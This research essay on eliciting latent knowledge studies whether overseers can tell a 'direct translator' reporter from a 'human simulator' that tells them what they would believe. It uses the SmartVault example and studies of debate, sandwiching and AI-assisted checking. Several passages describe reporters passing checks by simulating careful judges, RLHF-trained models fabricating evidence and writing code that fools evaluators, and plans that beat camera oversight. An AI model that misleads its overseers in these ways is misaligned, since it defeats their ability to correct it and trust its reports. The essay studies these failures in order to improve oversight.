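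Splitting the questions by subject helps, but similar scores within a subject can still hide disagreement. Shi and colleagues also compared people with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. On 238 reasoning questions, people scored 39.9% and the model 40.3%, and exactly one of them was right on 33% of the questions. On 105 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether an overseer can spot sabotage by an AI agent, people scored 61.0% and the model 63.8%. Exactly one of them was right on 43% of the transcripts, close to the 47% expected if their errors were independent. The sample is small and the model weak, but these questions are among the most similar in the study to asking whether the diamond is still in the vault.

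## Finding and checking the cases of disagreement

Because Shi and colleagues already knew which transcripts contained sabotage, they could count the ones on which people and a model disagreed. An overseer doesn't know this, and comparing the reporter's answers with the overseer's own won't reveal the disagreements, because a human simulator agrees with the overseer everywhere. Premise 3 therefore requires that overseers can find questions on which the model knows better, without knowing what it knows, and can then determine the correct answers.

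### Finding cases without an answer key

Developers can train several reporters on the same predictor, varying the training data or the random starting point, and look at the questions the reporters answer differently. In the running example, a direct translator and a human simulator would differ on 800 of 10,000 questions. Developers wouldn't need to know which reporter was which, since any question on which they differ is worth checking carefully. If developers picked questions at random, they would have to check about a dozen to find one of the 800.

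Looking for disagreement among reporters fails if they are all simulators. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, makes this objection to a related idea, training many reporters and keeping those that agree with the rest. If training tends to produce simulators, this rule may discard the only honest reporter. It seems better to investigate a lone dissenter. The center thinks including even one direct translator in the group would provide most of the benefit.

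Some entrants hoped to get more variety by showing each reporter a random part of the predictor's internal activity. Some parts might contain enough information to translate but not enough to work out what a person would believe. But if simulating a person takes much less information than translating, any part large enough for the translator will also be large enough for the simulator. Also, two simulators that model slightly different people will disagree on borderline questions, and checking those disagreements will waste time.

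Developers can also look for questions that people would be unsure about but the model would not. A reporter that simulates an unsure person should hedge, giving roughly even odds on a yes-or-no question, while a direct translator should answer confidently if the predictor knows the answer. The same contrast might help developers interpret the network's activations, since a model trained on human text may represent both whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it. They could search for features that behave logically like beliefs, giving a high probability to a statement and a low one to its negation, without using labels for which statements are true. If they found two such features, the one that stayed confident on questions people are unsure about would be the better candidate for the model's own belief.

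There is some support for the ingredients. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier work that recovered truth-related information from language models' activations without labels, and other work finding that models could often estimate whether their own answers were right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's confidence separates the questions it is better at from those people are better at. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and rated 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They sampled its verdict 50 times per sentence and used agreement among the valid samples as its confidence.

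When the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, which happened on 280 sentences, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Based on the published totals, the fact-checker was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences, and the majority vote on about 82%. So a developer looking for things the model knows and people don't should start with the sentences where the model is confident, though people will also be right about most of these sentences.

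However, the owner of the SmartVault sees a diamond on camera and is confident it is safe, so the simulator confidently says the same. Looking for questions on which people are unsure therefore misses those on which something has fooled them, which are more dangerous. Developers might use the questions people know they can't answer to work out which internal feature tracks the model's belief, then read that feature on questions where people have been fooled. That assumes the same feature tracks the model's belief on both kinds of question, and that it doesn't track something else, such as what a well-read expert would say.

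The remaining approach, which Christiano and colleagues describe, compares two situations with almost the same actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. In an example from the prize review, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room, and steals the diamond behind it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. Suppose the tenth attempt, at about two thousandths of a second, is the first in which the screen goes up entirely between two camera frames. The direct translator reports a theft on all ten attempts, while the human simulator reports a theft on the first nine and reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth.

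An overseer can find this suspicious without seeing the tenth theft. If they can label the ninth attempt and know that only the speed of the screen has changed, they can infer what happened in the tenth. The comparison therefore lets them find and check the case at the same time, but only for tampering that they can already imagine and vary step by step.

To catch unfamiliar tampering, developers would have to look for situations that the predictor represents as close together. The Alignment Research Center doubts that closeness inside a network reliably means closeness in the world. If a predictor stores what it knows as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the facts it describes. The world can also change abruptly, as when a small difference in a ball's momentum puts it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

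A reporter might also learn to prepare for such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues point out that if developers choose the comparisons at random, the reporter can't tell which other answers it will have to be consistent with, so honesty might be the easiest way to stay consistent. They still suspect that the reporter can always cheat by giving whatever answers satisfy the checks people can apply, though they call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

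### What makes a case checkable

Once developers have found a suspicious question, someone has to answer it better than the overseer first did. More time is enough when the answer is in material the overseer already has. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, these participants got 48.6% right, while the best published result for people with no time limit was about 94%. The vault's owner might also answer more accurately after going through all the footage slowly, but this wouldn't help if the footage is fake.

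Experts help when the overseer lacks knowledge rather than time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had confirmed the reasoning in these solutions or marked the errors. On some of the tasks, experts were better critics than the best models tested. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so experts probably have this advantage on fewer of the tasks now.

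Extra sensors and waiting both give overseers new evidence, rather than helping them judge the evidence they already have. A scale under the pedestal might reveal a fake of the wrong weight. A sensor that the predictor has never been trained on is especially useful, because the search for good-looking plans can't have selected them for fooling that sensor. Waiting works if the fake screen eventually rips, or if a jeweller tests the stone when the owner tries to sell it. By then the real diamond is long gone, so developers can learn which reporter they have, but too late to protect the diamond. Waiting also won't reveal a theft that never leaves a trace.

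The person who made a plan can settle questions about it that nobody else can. For example, the trusted operator might try to fool the overseer by exploiting one of the camera's hundred software weaknesses, chosen at random. If the overseer has time to examine only three, also chosen at random, the overseer will miss the right one 97 times in 100, even though the two are equally able. The operator's advantage can be even larger, since anyone can quickly encrypt a message that an equally clever person could not decode in a lifetime.

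These labels will sometimes penalize a direct translator for an honest answer, because the operator's trick fooled the predictor too. They also cover only tricks that a person can invent.

AI assistance can strengthen any of these checks, for instance by finding the few seconds of footage that matter or suggesting which of the hundred weaknesses to examine. It could even help people discover new facts about cameras. Christiano and colleagues worry about the cost. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, and they think the second might well cost far more to train.

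### A reporter that simulates the checker

Suppose the developers do all of this and retrain the reporter on the careful answers. Let *c(x)* be the conclusion of the careful check in situation *x*. A reporter that simulates the overseer's first belief answers *h(x)*, so it fails whenever the check overturns that belief. But a reporter could instead learn to predict *c(x)*, and it would then pass every check the developers made.

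The direct translator, which answers *m(x)*, does worse because mistakes in the checks count against it, as labelling errors did. Careful checks can therefore expose a simulator only if it is hasty.

Each kind of check faces an objection from Christiano and colleagues, who explain why the operator's labels are unlikely to separate a thorough simulator from a direct translator. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal after the operator exploits a weakness, it has presumably detected that weakness, so a simulator with access to the predictor's work can find it too. If the predictor has missed the weakness, the translator also gets the question wrong.

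Waiting for later footage works no better, because the reporter can use the predictor's forecast of that footage to answer as a person would after watching the screen rip. Once the developers train the predictor on a new sensor, the reporter can simulate someone who has read that sensor. If AI assistants help with the labels, the reporter can simulate a person with assistants. Friedl and colleagues prefer the term "evaluation simulator" to "human simulator" because the evaluation need not come from a person.

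Several entrants to the prize contest tried to get around this by extrapolating from a series of judges, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on, each more careful than the last, whose answers eventually become correct. Developers train the reporter on the judges they can consult, up to *H*(*N*), and hope that it generalizes to correct answers. But the reporter may instead learn to answer as a slightly more careful judge, *H*(*M*), would, and it will then be wrong whenever that judge would be fooled.

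Developers can make this harder by telling the reporter which judge gave each training answer. The reporter then has to reproduce the hasty judges' mistakes as well, so it can't answer everything as *H*(*M*) would. It probably learns how the answers depend on the judge's level of care, over the range of levels in the data. Nobody has good grounds for predicting what it will do when asked for a level of care that no real judge has reached. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* relies on this kind of extrapolation when a model is told to act as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

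One reply to the objection is that, even if all of this is true, the better simulator may do little harm. If careful checks uncover nearly everything the model knows, a reporter that always gives the answer those checks would produce is nearly truthful. The owner of the vault has little reason to mind whether the reporter says "the diamond is gone" because it translated the predictor's belief or because it predicted what an inspector would find. The Alignment Research Center allows for this possibility, noting that a simulator of people with AI assistants may be one that "gives the right answer to every question".

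In the running example, the model is right and the overseer's first belief is wrong on 500 of 10,000 questions. Suppose a careful check would correct the overseer on 450 of them. The hasty simulator misleads people on all 500, while the careful simulator misleads them only on the remaining 50. On the 300 questions where only the overseer was right, the careful simulator will probably give better answers than the direct translator.

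So the gap has to be small between the model and the best available check, rather than between the model and the overseer's first belief. This helps the small-gap argument considerably, since a team with a week, a laboratory and AI assistants can learn far more than one person watching a screen. The argument then also depends on which checks developers actually use to produce labels, because training does not push the reporter to simulate a check that they could perform but never use for this purpose.

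The remaining 50 questions could still be harmful. In the earlier example, the 500 questions included 100 of the 200 about tampering with the camera. If careful checks corrected the overseer on all 400 routine questions but on only 50 of the 100 about tampering, the remaining gap would be 0.5% across all questions and 25% on tampering questions. This pattern seems fairly likely because routine mistakes are usually easier to check than deliberate deception.

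### How well people check with help

How much of the gap a check closes is partly an empirical question, which Cotra proposed studying through *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting experts, who judge the results only at the end. The non-experts stand in for future overseers, who won't have experts to check their results.

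Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some had exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and professional subjects, and others had the story questions with the five-minute limit. On both tasks, the model's help closed more than half of the gap between unaided people's scores and published estimates of experts' scores. People working with the model also scored about ten points higher than the model's best score alone. They learned to ask about each option separately, clearing the conversation each time, and to ask for quotations that they could look up in the story.

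Some features of the design made success easier. Participants saw the right answer after each question, but a real overseer would not. The researchers also left out one participant in five on each task because that person had outscored the model unaided. Confidence was a poor guide to whether a question was settled. When the participants' combined answer reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on exam questions and 12% on stories.

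Later work cast doubt on how much checking had taken place. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the conversations and found that, on exam questions, participants who got the answer right had written fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Participants did best when they had written none. The pattern did not appear on the story questions. On the exam questions, it suggests that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. A person and a model combined in this way can outscore either one alone without ever catching a mistake. This approach would not help against a human simulator, because on questions that a person can't answer, the simulator returns what that person would have guessed.

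Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers, using questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online, and half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look into. Jain and colleagues showed raters different parts of their fact-checker's output on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development. Some participants first read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that had to defend one of the statements, whether it was true or false.

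| Help tested | People without it | People with it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a model, exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 57.2% | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Chat with a model, timed story questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 48.6% | 76.8% | 66.9% |
| Suggestions for online research (Recchia and colleagues) | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
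| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| A single adviser (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |

The results vary widely, and this seems to depend partly on whether the help gives people something they can verify. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning, accuracy rose from about 71% to 84–86% on sentences where the verdict was right. But it fell below the unassisted level where the verdict was wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit. Showing them only search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% where the verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong.

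The 79.3% figure perhaps comes closest here to directly measuring the relevant gap between the fact-checker and a human rater. On these difficult sentences, a rater with the best form of help still missed about a fifth of what the fact-checker got right. Several raters together did better in a later round, when a majority vote of people with search results and quotations was right on 84.5% of the same sentences, including those the fact-checker got wrong.

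Other studies of assistance that points to specific evidence or faults are fairly encouraging. *FindTheFlaws* cites a 2022 experiment in which critiques written by a model helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, though this task was much simpler than the problems an overseer of advanced AI would face. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had people review court cases that the plaintiff stood to win because the defendant had not responded. An AI assistant helped them check whether each case met seven requirements. Precision stayed the same or improved on all seven, and recall did so on six. The assistant alone also did better than unaided reviewers, but people using it did better still. A list of requirements is probably easier to check than an open question such as whether a plan is safe.

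The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had plenty of material to verify but rarely managed to use it to challenge the model's answers. After their research, they were *more* confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, and many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts later judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A careful check that begins with the model's answer may thus end up endorsing it. It is probably worth having the checker form an opinion before seeing the reporter's answer, where possible.

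Debate is meant to address this by ensuring that somebody argues the other side. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped and the single adviser didn't, but accuracy with debate was still only 57.6%, not far above chance. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to hold a false belief about the general topic. Counting only people who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after reading a debate raised accuracy to 74%. Combining the votes of small groups, weighted by confidence, raised it from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Letting people discuss the question afterwards added nothing.

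A careful check is supposed to correct mistaken first beliefs, so the results for people who start out wrong matter most. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and found it 10% better overall than a single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs, but only 4.7% for sceptics, who tended to misjudge the claims at first. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a one-round debate on their difficult sentences.

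The best available check also changes as people gain experience. With practice, the unaided accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and assistance that included verdicts, reasoning and confidence scores made the raters less accurate.

Developers who can't afford enough human checkers may turn to weaker AI systems, but the evidence on how well these judge is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to using debate to help a weak judge label a stronger model's answers. It also cites a comparison of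 four oversight games. Debate worked best at a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

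## How many checks reveal a human simulator, and what selection does to rare errors

One wrong answer is weak evidence that a reporter is a human simulator, because whatever fooled the overseer may have fooled the predictor too. When developers can't tell from the predictor's forecasts what it believed, they have to look for a pattern over many cases. A simulator makes the overseer's mistakes nearly every time, whereas a translator makes the predictor's mistakes, which only sometimes match the overseer's.

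### Counting repeated mistakes

In the running example, the overseer is wrong on 10% of the yes-or-no questions, and on 5% of the questions the model is wrong too. So when a check correctly overturns the overseer's first belief, a direct translator gives the same wrong answer as the overseer half the time. A perfect simulator always gives that answer. Suppose a real simulator gives it 90% of the time, because people make some mistakes that it can't predict.

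Each repeated mistake multiplies the odds that the reporter is a simulator by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If developers initially think a simulator and a translator are equally likely, the odds rise to 1.8 to 1 after one repeated mistake and about 34 to 1 after six in a row. If they initially think a translator is ten times as likely, the odds after the same six are only 3.4 to 1.

A right answer in one of these cases multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which cancels nearly three repeats. Since a simulator has only a 53% chance of giving no right answers in six cases, developers would typically need about ten cases to reach odds of 34 to 1 that a real simulator is one.

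They also have to find the cases. If they check questions at random and the checks expose half of the overseer's errors, the expected numbers are:

| Overseer's error rate | Random checks for six cases | Random checks for ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 200 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| 0.2% | 6,000 | 10,000 |

If each check takes an expert one working day, 120 checks would take about half a year and 6,000 would take about 24 years. Searching for likely disagreements would reduce the number of checks, but it may also change how often a translator repeats the overseer's mistakes.

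Questions with many possible answers make better tests. In Kim and colleagues' data, on the set where most questions had ten options, two language models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. If that held for the overseer and the model here, a translator would repeat the overseer's exact mistake only 21% of the time. Three repeats in a row would then give odds of about 79 to 1 in favor of a simulator.

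Developers can get some evidence without checks by counting how often the reporter disagrees with the overseer. In the running example, a translator would disagree on 8% of questions, or about ten in 120, so a reporter that never disagrees is suspicious. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person also disagrees with the overseer's first belief, so a normal rate of disagreement doesn't show that the reporter is a translator.

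### When the assumptions fail

The factor of 1.8 depends on knowing that a translator repeats half of the overseer's mistakes. To measure that rate directly, developers would need to know which questions the model gets wrong, but they built the reporter because they don't know what the model believes. They could estimate the rate from similar models, or from questions on which the predictor's forecasts reveal what it believes. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was wrong on about 59% of the questions that people got wrong, though it may not always have chosen the same wrong answer as they did.

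If the true rate were 80%, each repeat would multiply the odds by only 1.125. Six in a row would multiply them by about 2, and developers would need 30 in a row to multiply them by 34. Developers who assumed a rate of 50% would still calculate a factor of 34 after six, and they would mistake an honest reporter for a human simulator about a quarter of the time. If the true rate were 90%, repeats would provide no evidence.

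Mistaken checks may do more damage. On yes-or-no questions, a check's accuracy exceeds the overseer's by the share of beliefs it rightly overturns minus the share it wrongly overturns. If the check errs as often as the overseer, these shares are equal, so half of the beliefs it overturns were right. In those cases the model was usually right too, so an honest reporter gave the same answer as the overseer, and the developers wrongly count that answer as repeating the overseer's mistake.

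In the running example, a translator would then seem to repeat about 73% of the overseer's mistakes instead of 50%. A simulator would seem to repeat about 95%, assuming it nearly always matches the overseer when the overseer is right. Six repeats in a row would favor a simulator over a translator by a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 1. A translator would do this about 16% of the time, compared with 1.6% if the checks were reliable.

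When the overseer rarely errs, even a good check can cause this problem. With an error rate of 0.2%, 6,000 checks expose six real mistakes. If the check also wrongly overturns 0.5% of right answers, it adds about 30 false mistakes. A translator would match the overseer in roughly 33 of these 36 cases and a simulator in roughly 35, so each match would hardly change the odds of one over the other. A small knowledge gap therefore requires more checks and far more accurate ones.

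People's ratings can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Verdicts on whether a diamond is real should vary less than ratings of quality. The paper suggests collecting ratings twice to find items that people rate inconsistently, and developers could also repeat their checks. This would reveal careless mistakes, but not errors caused by a fake that fools the inspector every time.

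It also helps if checkers can decline to answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong, and using only the judgements that people remain confident about. They accept that people would often be unsure. The test described here would then need more checks for each usable case, but fewer of those cases would be false.

The last assumption is that the cases people can check resemble the ones they can't. Six repeated mistakes about doors and lighting don't show how the reporter answers questions about tampering, because it might translate when answering one kind of question and simulate people when answering the other. The half of the overseer's errors that checks never expose could easily include most of the successful tampering.

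A simulator of the careful check would pass this test, but it may do suspiciously well. A translator should repeat about half of the overseer's mistakes, because the model shares them. If a simulator of the check avoids them 90% of the time, six right answers in a row favour it over a translator by the same 34 to 1. In this example, a middling score therefore suggests honesty. The test fails if the checks mostly expose mistakes the model doesn't make, because a translator will then also get nearly everything right.

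### What a search does to a rare mistake

Even if a human simulator seldom misleads people on average, it may mislead them about the plan that the vault's owner carries out, because a search picks that plan. Suppose 0.1% of possible plans look good to people but lose the diamond. A search over 1,000 plans will include at least one such plan about 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^1000 is about 0.63. The search may then pick that plan over all those that keep the diamond safe, and a human simulator won't reveal the problem.

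How much the search increases the risk depends on how the bad plans score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact result about choosing the highest-scoring of *N* random candidates. They apply it to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but it holds for any flaw. If a plan is either bad or not, and no two plans tie, their result implies:

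chance that the chosen plan is bad = *p* × *N* × (average of *U*^(*N*−1) over bad plans)

Here *p* is the share of plans that are bad, and *U* is a plan's rank, from 0 for the lowest-scoring plan to 1 for the highest. As *N* grows, *U*^(*N*−1) becomes tiny except for plans very near the top, so only the bad plans among the very best-looking ones matter. With *p* at 0.1%, the formula gives these chances:

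| Where the bad plans score | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly among all plans | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Spread evenly over the top 10% | 0.65% | 1% | 1% |
| Spread evenly over the top 1% | 0.96% | 6.3% | 10% |
| Above every other plan | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Searching over more plans makes rare errors more common only if the bad plans look better than the good ones. If they look better than all the others, a mistake that affects one plan in a thousand affects most of the plans the owner carries out.

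There is reason to expect bad plans near the top of the ranking, because a successful defence of the vault might show a struggle or a damaged door, while a fake video can show a perfectly quiet room. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a replaced picture could look like almost anything, and will look normal only if somebody worked hard to make it so. Accidental tampering should therefore usually look odd, which keeps *p* small, but a search for good-looking plans selects for the exceptions.

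### Training a model for approval

Training can have the same effect as searching. In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to predict people's judgements, then train the language model to score well on it while staying fairly close to its original behaviour. Shapira and colleagues show that this makes a flaw more common if it is over-represented among highly rewarded answers. Suppose 0.1% of answers are misleading and each earns one unit more reward than any other answer. In their idealised model, the share of misleading answers rises to 0.27% when the strength of training is 1, and to 52% when it is 7.

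They also tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's wrong suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool made agreement more likely on those questions and correction more likely on the rest. Optimising for approval thus helped on most questions, which fits the small-gap argument, but did harm on a substantial minority.

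The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. Applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false, and in the worst cases the vault's owner doesn't know.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether training for approval misleads real people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people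 mostly wrote simple tests.

People then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after training. On the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could see the text. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct.

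| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The reading task has only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators didn't seem to make less effort, since they used all their time on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but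 only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding actual correctness. This made the outputs more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused much of the problem. A classifier that used the model's internal activations detected the misleading outputs little better than chance, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code.

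In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward models never saw the text that the questions were about, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The language model saw only the beginning of the text during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened texts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the researchers reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

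They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full text and switching to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they removed the full text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real human evaluation has similar limits. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper had not mentioned this, and that developers would normally regard it as a bug.

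The rebuttal seems convincing that training for approval need not leave accuracy unchanged. It is weaker evidence on whether the remaining wrong answers become more persuasive, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also reran only one of the three experiments. They found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, a milder fault than in the reading task, but didn't test how much this affected the results. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original paper probably exaggerates the effect.

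Their result somewhat supports the small-gap argument, because training for the reward model's approval made the answers more accurate when the reward model could see the evidence. The original experiment may be a better guide to cases where the judge lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Rewarding persuasion directly can make a model less truthful. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a simulated listener's belief. After 100 training steps against stubborn listeners, one model's made-up claims rose from about one per game to more than six. But developers who train for approval usually want accurate answers, and a judge who checks facts would penalise many of these claims.

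Results with human listeners are less clear. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that training a misaligned model to imitate persuasive text increased its effect on people's attitudes by a modest 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on preferences had no measurable additional effect. The researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, and they measured changes in attitude instead of mistakes about facts. Still, the result is evidence that preference training does not always make a model more persuasive.

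### Limited search and fresh checks

Developers could limit the problem of selection by searching less hard. If a random plan has probability *p* of being bad, the chance that the best-looking of *N* random plans is bad is at most *N* times *p*. With ten plans and a *p* of 0.1%, that is at most 1%, even if every bad plan looks better than every good one. Developers could also pick at random from the best-looking 10% of plans, though this would sacrifice some quality. The chance of picking a bad plan would again be at most 1%, however many plans they started with.

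These limits apply to a single decision. With a 1% risk per decision, the chance of choosing at least one bad plan in 100 decisions is about 63%. The limits also assume that *p* stays at 0.1%. If developers have already trained the system proposing the plans to seek approval, bad plans may be much more common before any search begins. Choosing among only ten of its proposals would then be riskier than it seems.

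Developers can also check the chosen plan carefully before carrying it out. Suppose the check catches 90% of bad plans and approves all good ones, and developers move on to the next-best plan whenever one fails. If each plan near the top has a 10% chance of being bad, the risk falls to about 1.1%. In the worst row of the earlier table, it falls from 63% to about 9.5%. This usually takes only a few checks per decision, which is far less work than checking thousands of random plans.

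A search that makes a simulator more harmful can also make it easier to detect, if developers check the plans the search chooses. If 10% of those plans are bad, developers need about 67 checks to find six cases in which people were fooled. With random plans, of which only 0.1% are bad, they would need about 6,700. However, the search may find plans that fool the predictor as well as people, so developers can't assume that a translator would repeat people's mistakes at the usual rate.

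This reply works best if the check's mistakes are unrelated to the reasons a plan looked good. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may miss the problem because the same arguments can persuade them too. Changing the judge may not be enough. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained to persuade one listener model also became more persuasive to listener models from two other developers.

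Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers. If they are right, somebody who had no part in proposing a plan should check it. Developers would also have to keep the results out of training. Otherwise training would reward plans for passing the check as well as for looking good, and the plans that passed would increasingly have flaws that the check tends to miss.

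## Which reporter training favours near human level

Developers would need fewer checks if training usually produced a direct translator. When two reporters fit the labels equally well, which one emerges depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others. A small knowledge gap could favour the direct translator by reducing the number of label errors that reward simulation and by keeping translation simple, since the model's concepts may still be close to people's.

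### Label errors that reward simulation

A wrong label favours a human simulator over a direct translator only when the model doesn't share the overseer's mistake. Suppose the overseer in the running example labels only questions they feel sure about, and this cuts their error rate from 10% to 0.1%. They then write ten wrong labels in 10,000. If the model still shares half of their mistakes, the direct translator gives the same wrong answer as the label on five of these questions and is penalised only on the other five.

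Those five help the simulator only if it can predict them. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) describes a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden from view, as do people who study the video later. If the model doesn't know about the chair either, the wrong label does no harm. If the model knows about the chair but doesn't realise that people will miss it, a simulator gets the label wrong as well. The label favours simulation only when the model knows both that the chair is there and that people will miss it.

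Christiano hopes for labels that "aren't wrong in any way that the model can identify", which is less demanding than perfect labels. This should be easier to achieve when the model knows little more than its overseers, because it can then identify few of their mistakes.

A *correct* label can also count against the translator, if the model is wrong about the answer but still predicts what the overseer will say. This is probably less common, because a model that predicts careful people will be sure of an answer would usually use that prediction as evidence for the answer.

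Slips of attention are mostly harmless because nobody can predict them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists noise first among five ways a model trained to imitate people could outperform them. Averaging people's answers cancels some of their errors, so a model that learns the typical answer does better than the typical person. If five overseers each independently misjudge 5% of videos, a majority of them will be wrong on only about 0.12%. Taking the majority doesn't help when a fake fools all five.

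Overseers' random mistakes can still give a simulator a small advantage if the reporter gives probabilities and training rewards it for matching how often people say yes. The simulator then benefits from learning, for example, that tired overseers make more mistakes on long videos. Collecting several labels for each question and keeping the majority answer would remove most of this advantage.

### The margin of error

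If a training method would produce a translator from perfect labels, it should still produce one when very few labels are wrong. Christiano and colleagues call the amount of error it can tolerate the "margin of error". They estimate that a method needing 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, which means the labels must contain almost no systematic errors. At an error rate of one in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 labels contain no errors, compared with about 37% at one in 10,000.

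The margin could be wider if training strongly favoured the translator. As a rough model, suppose training picks the reporter with the shortest total description, counting the reporter itself and a list of the labels it gets wrong. Identifying one label among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so five errors add about 66 bits to the translator's total. If the translator is otherwise 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator, training would still pick it with up to about 75 errors.

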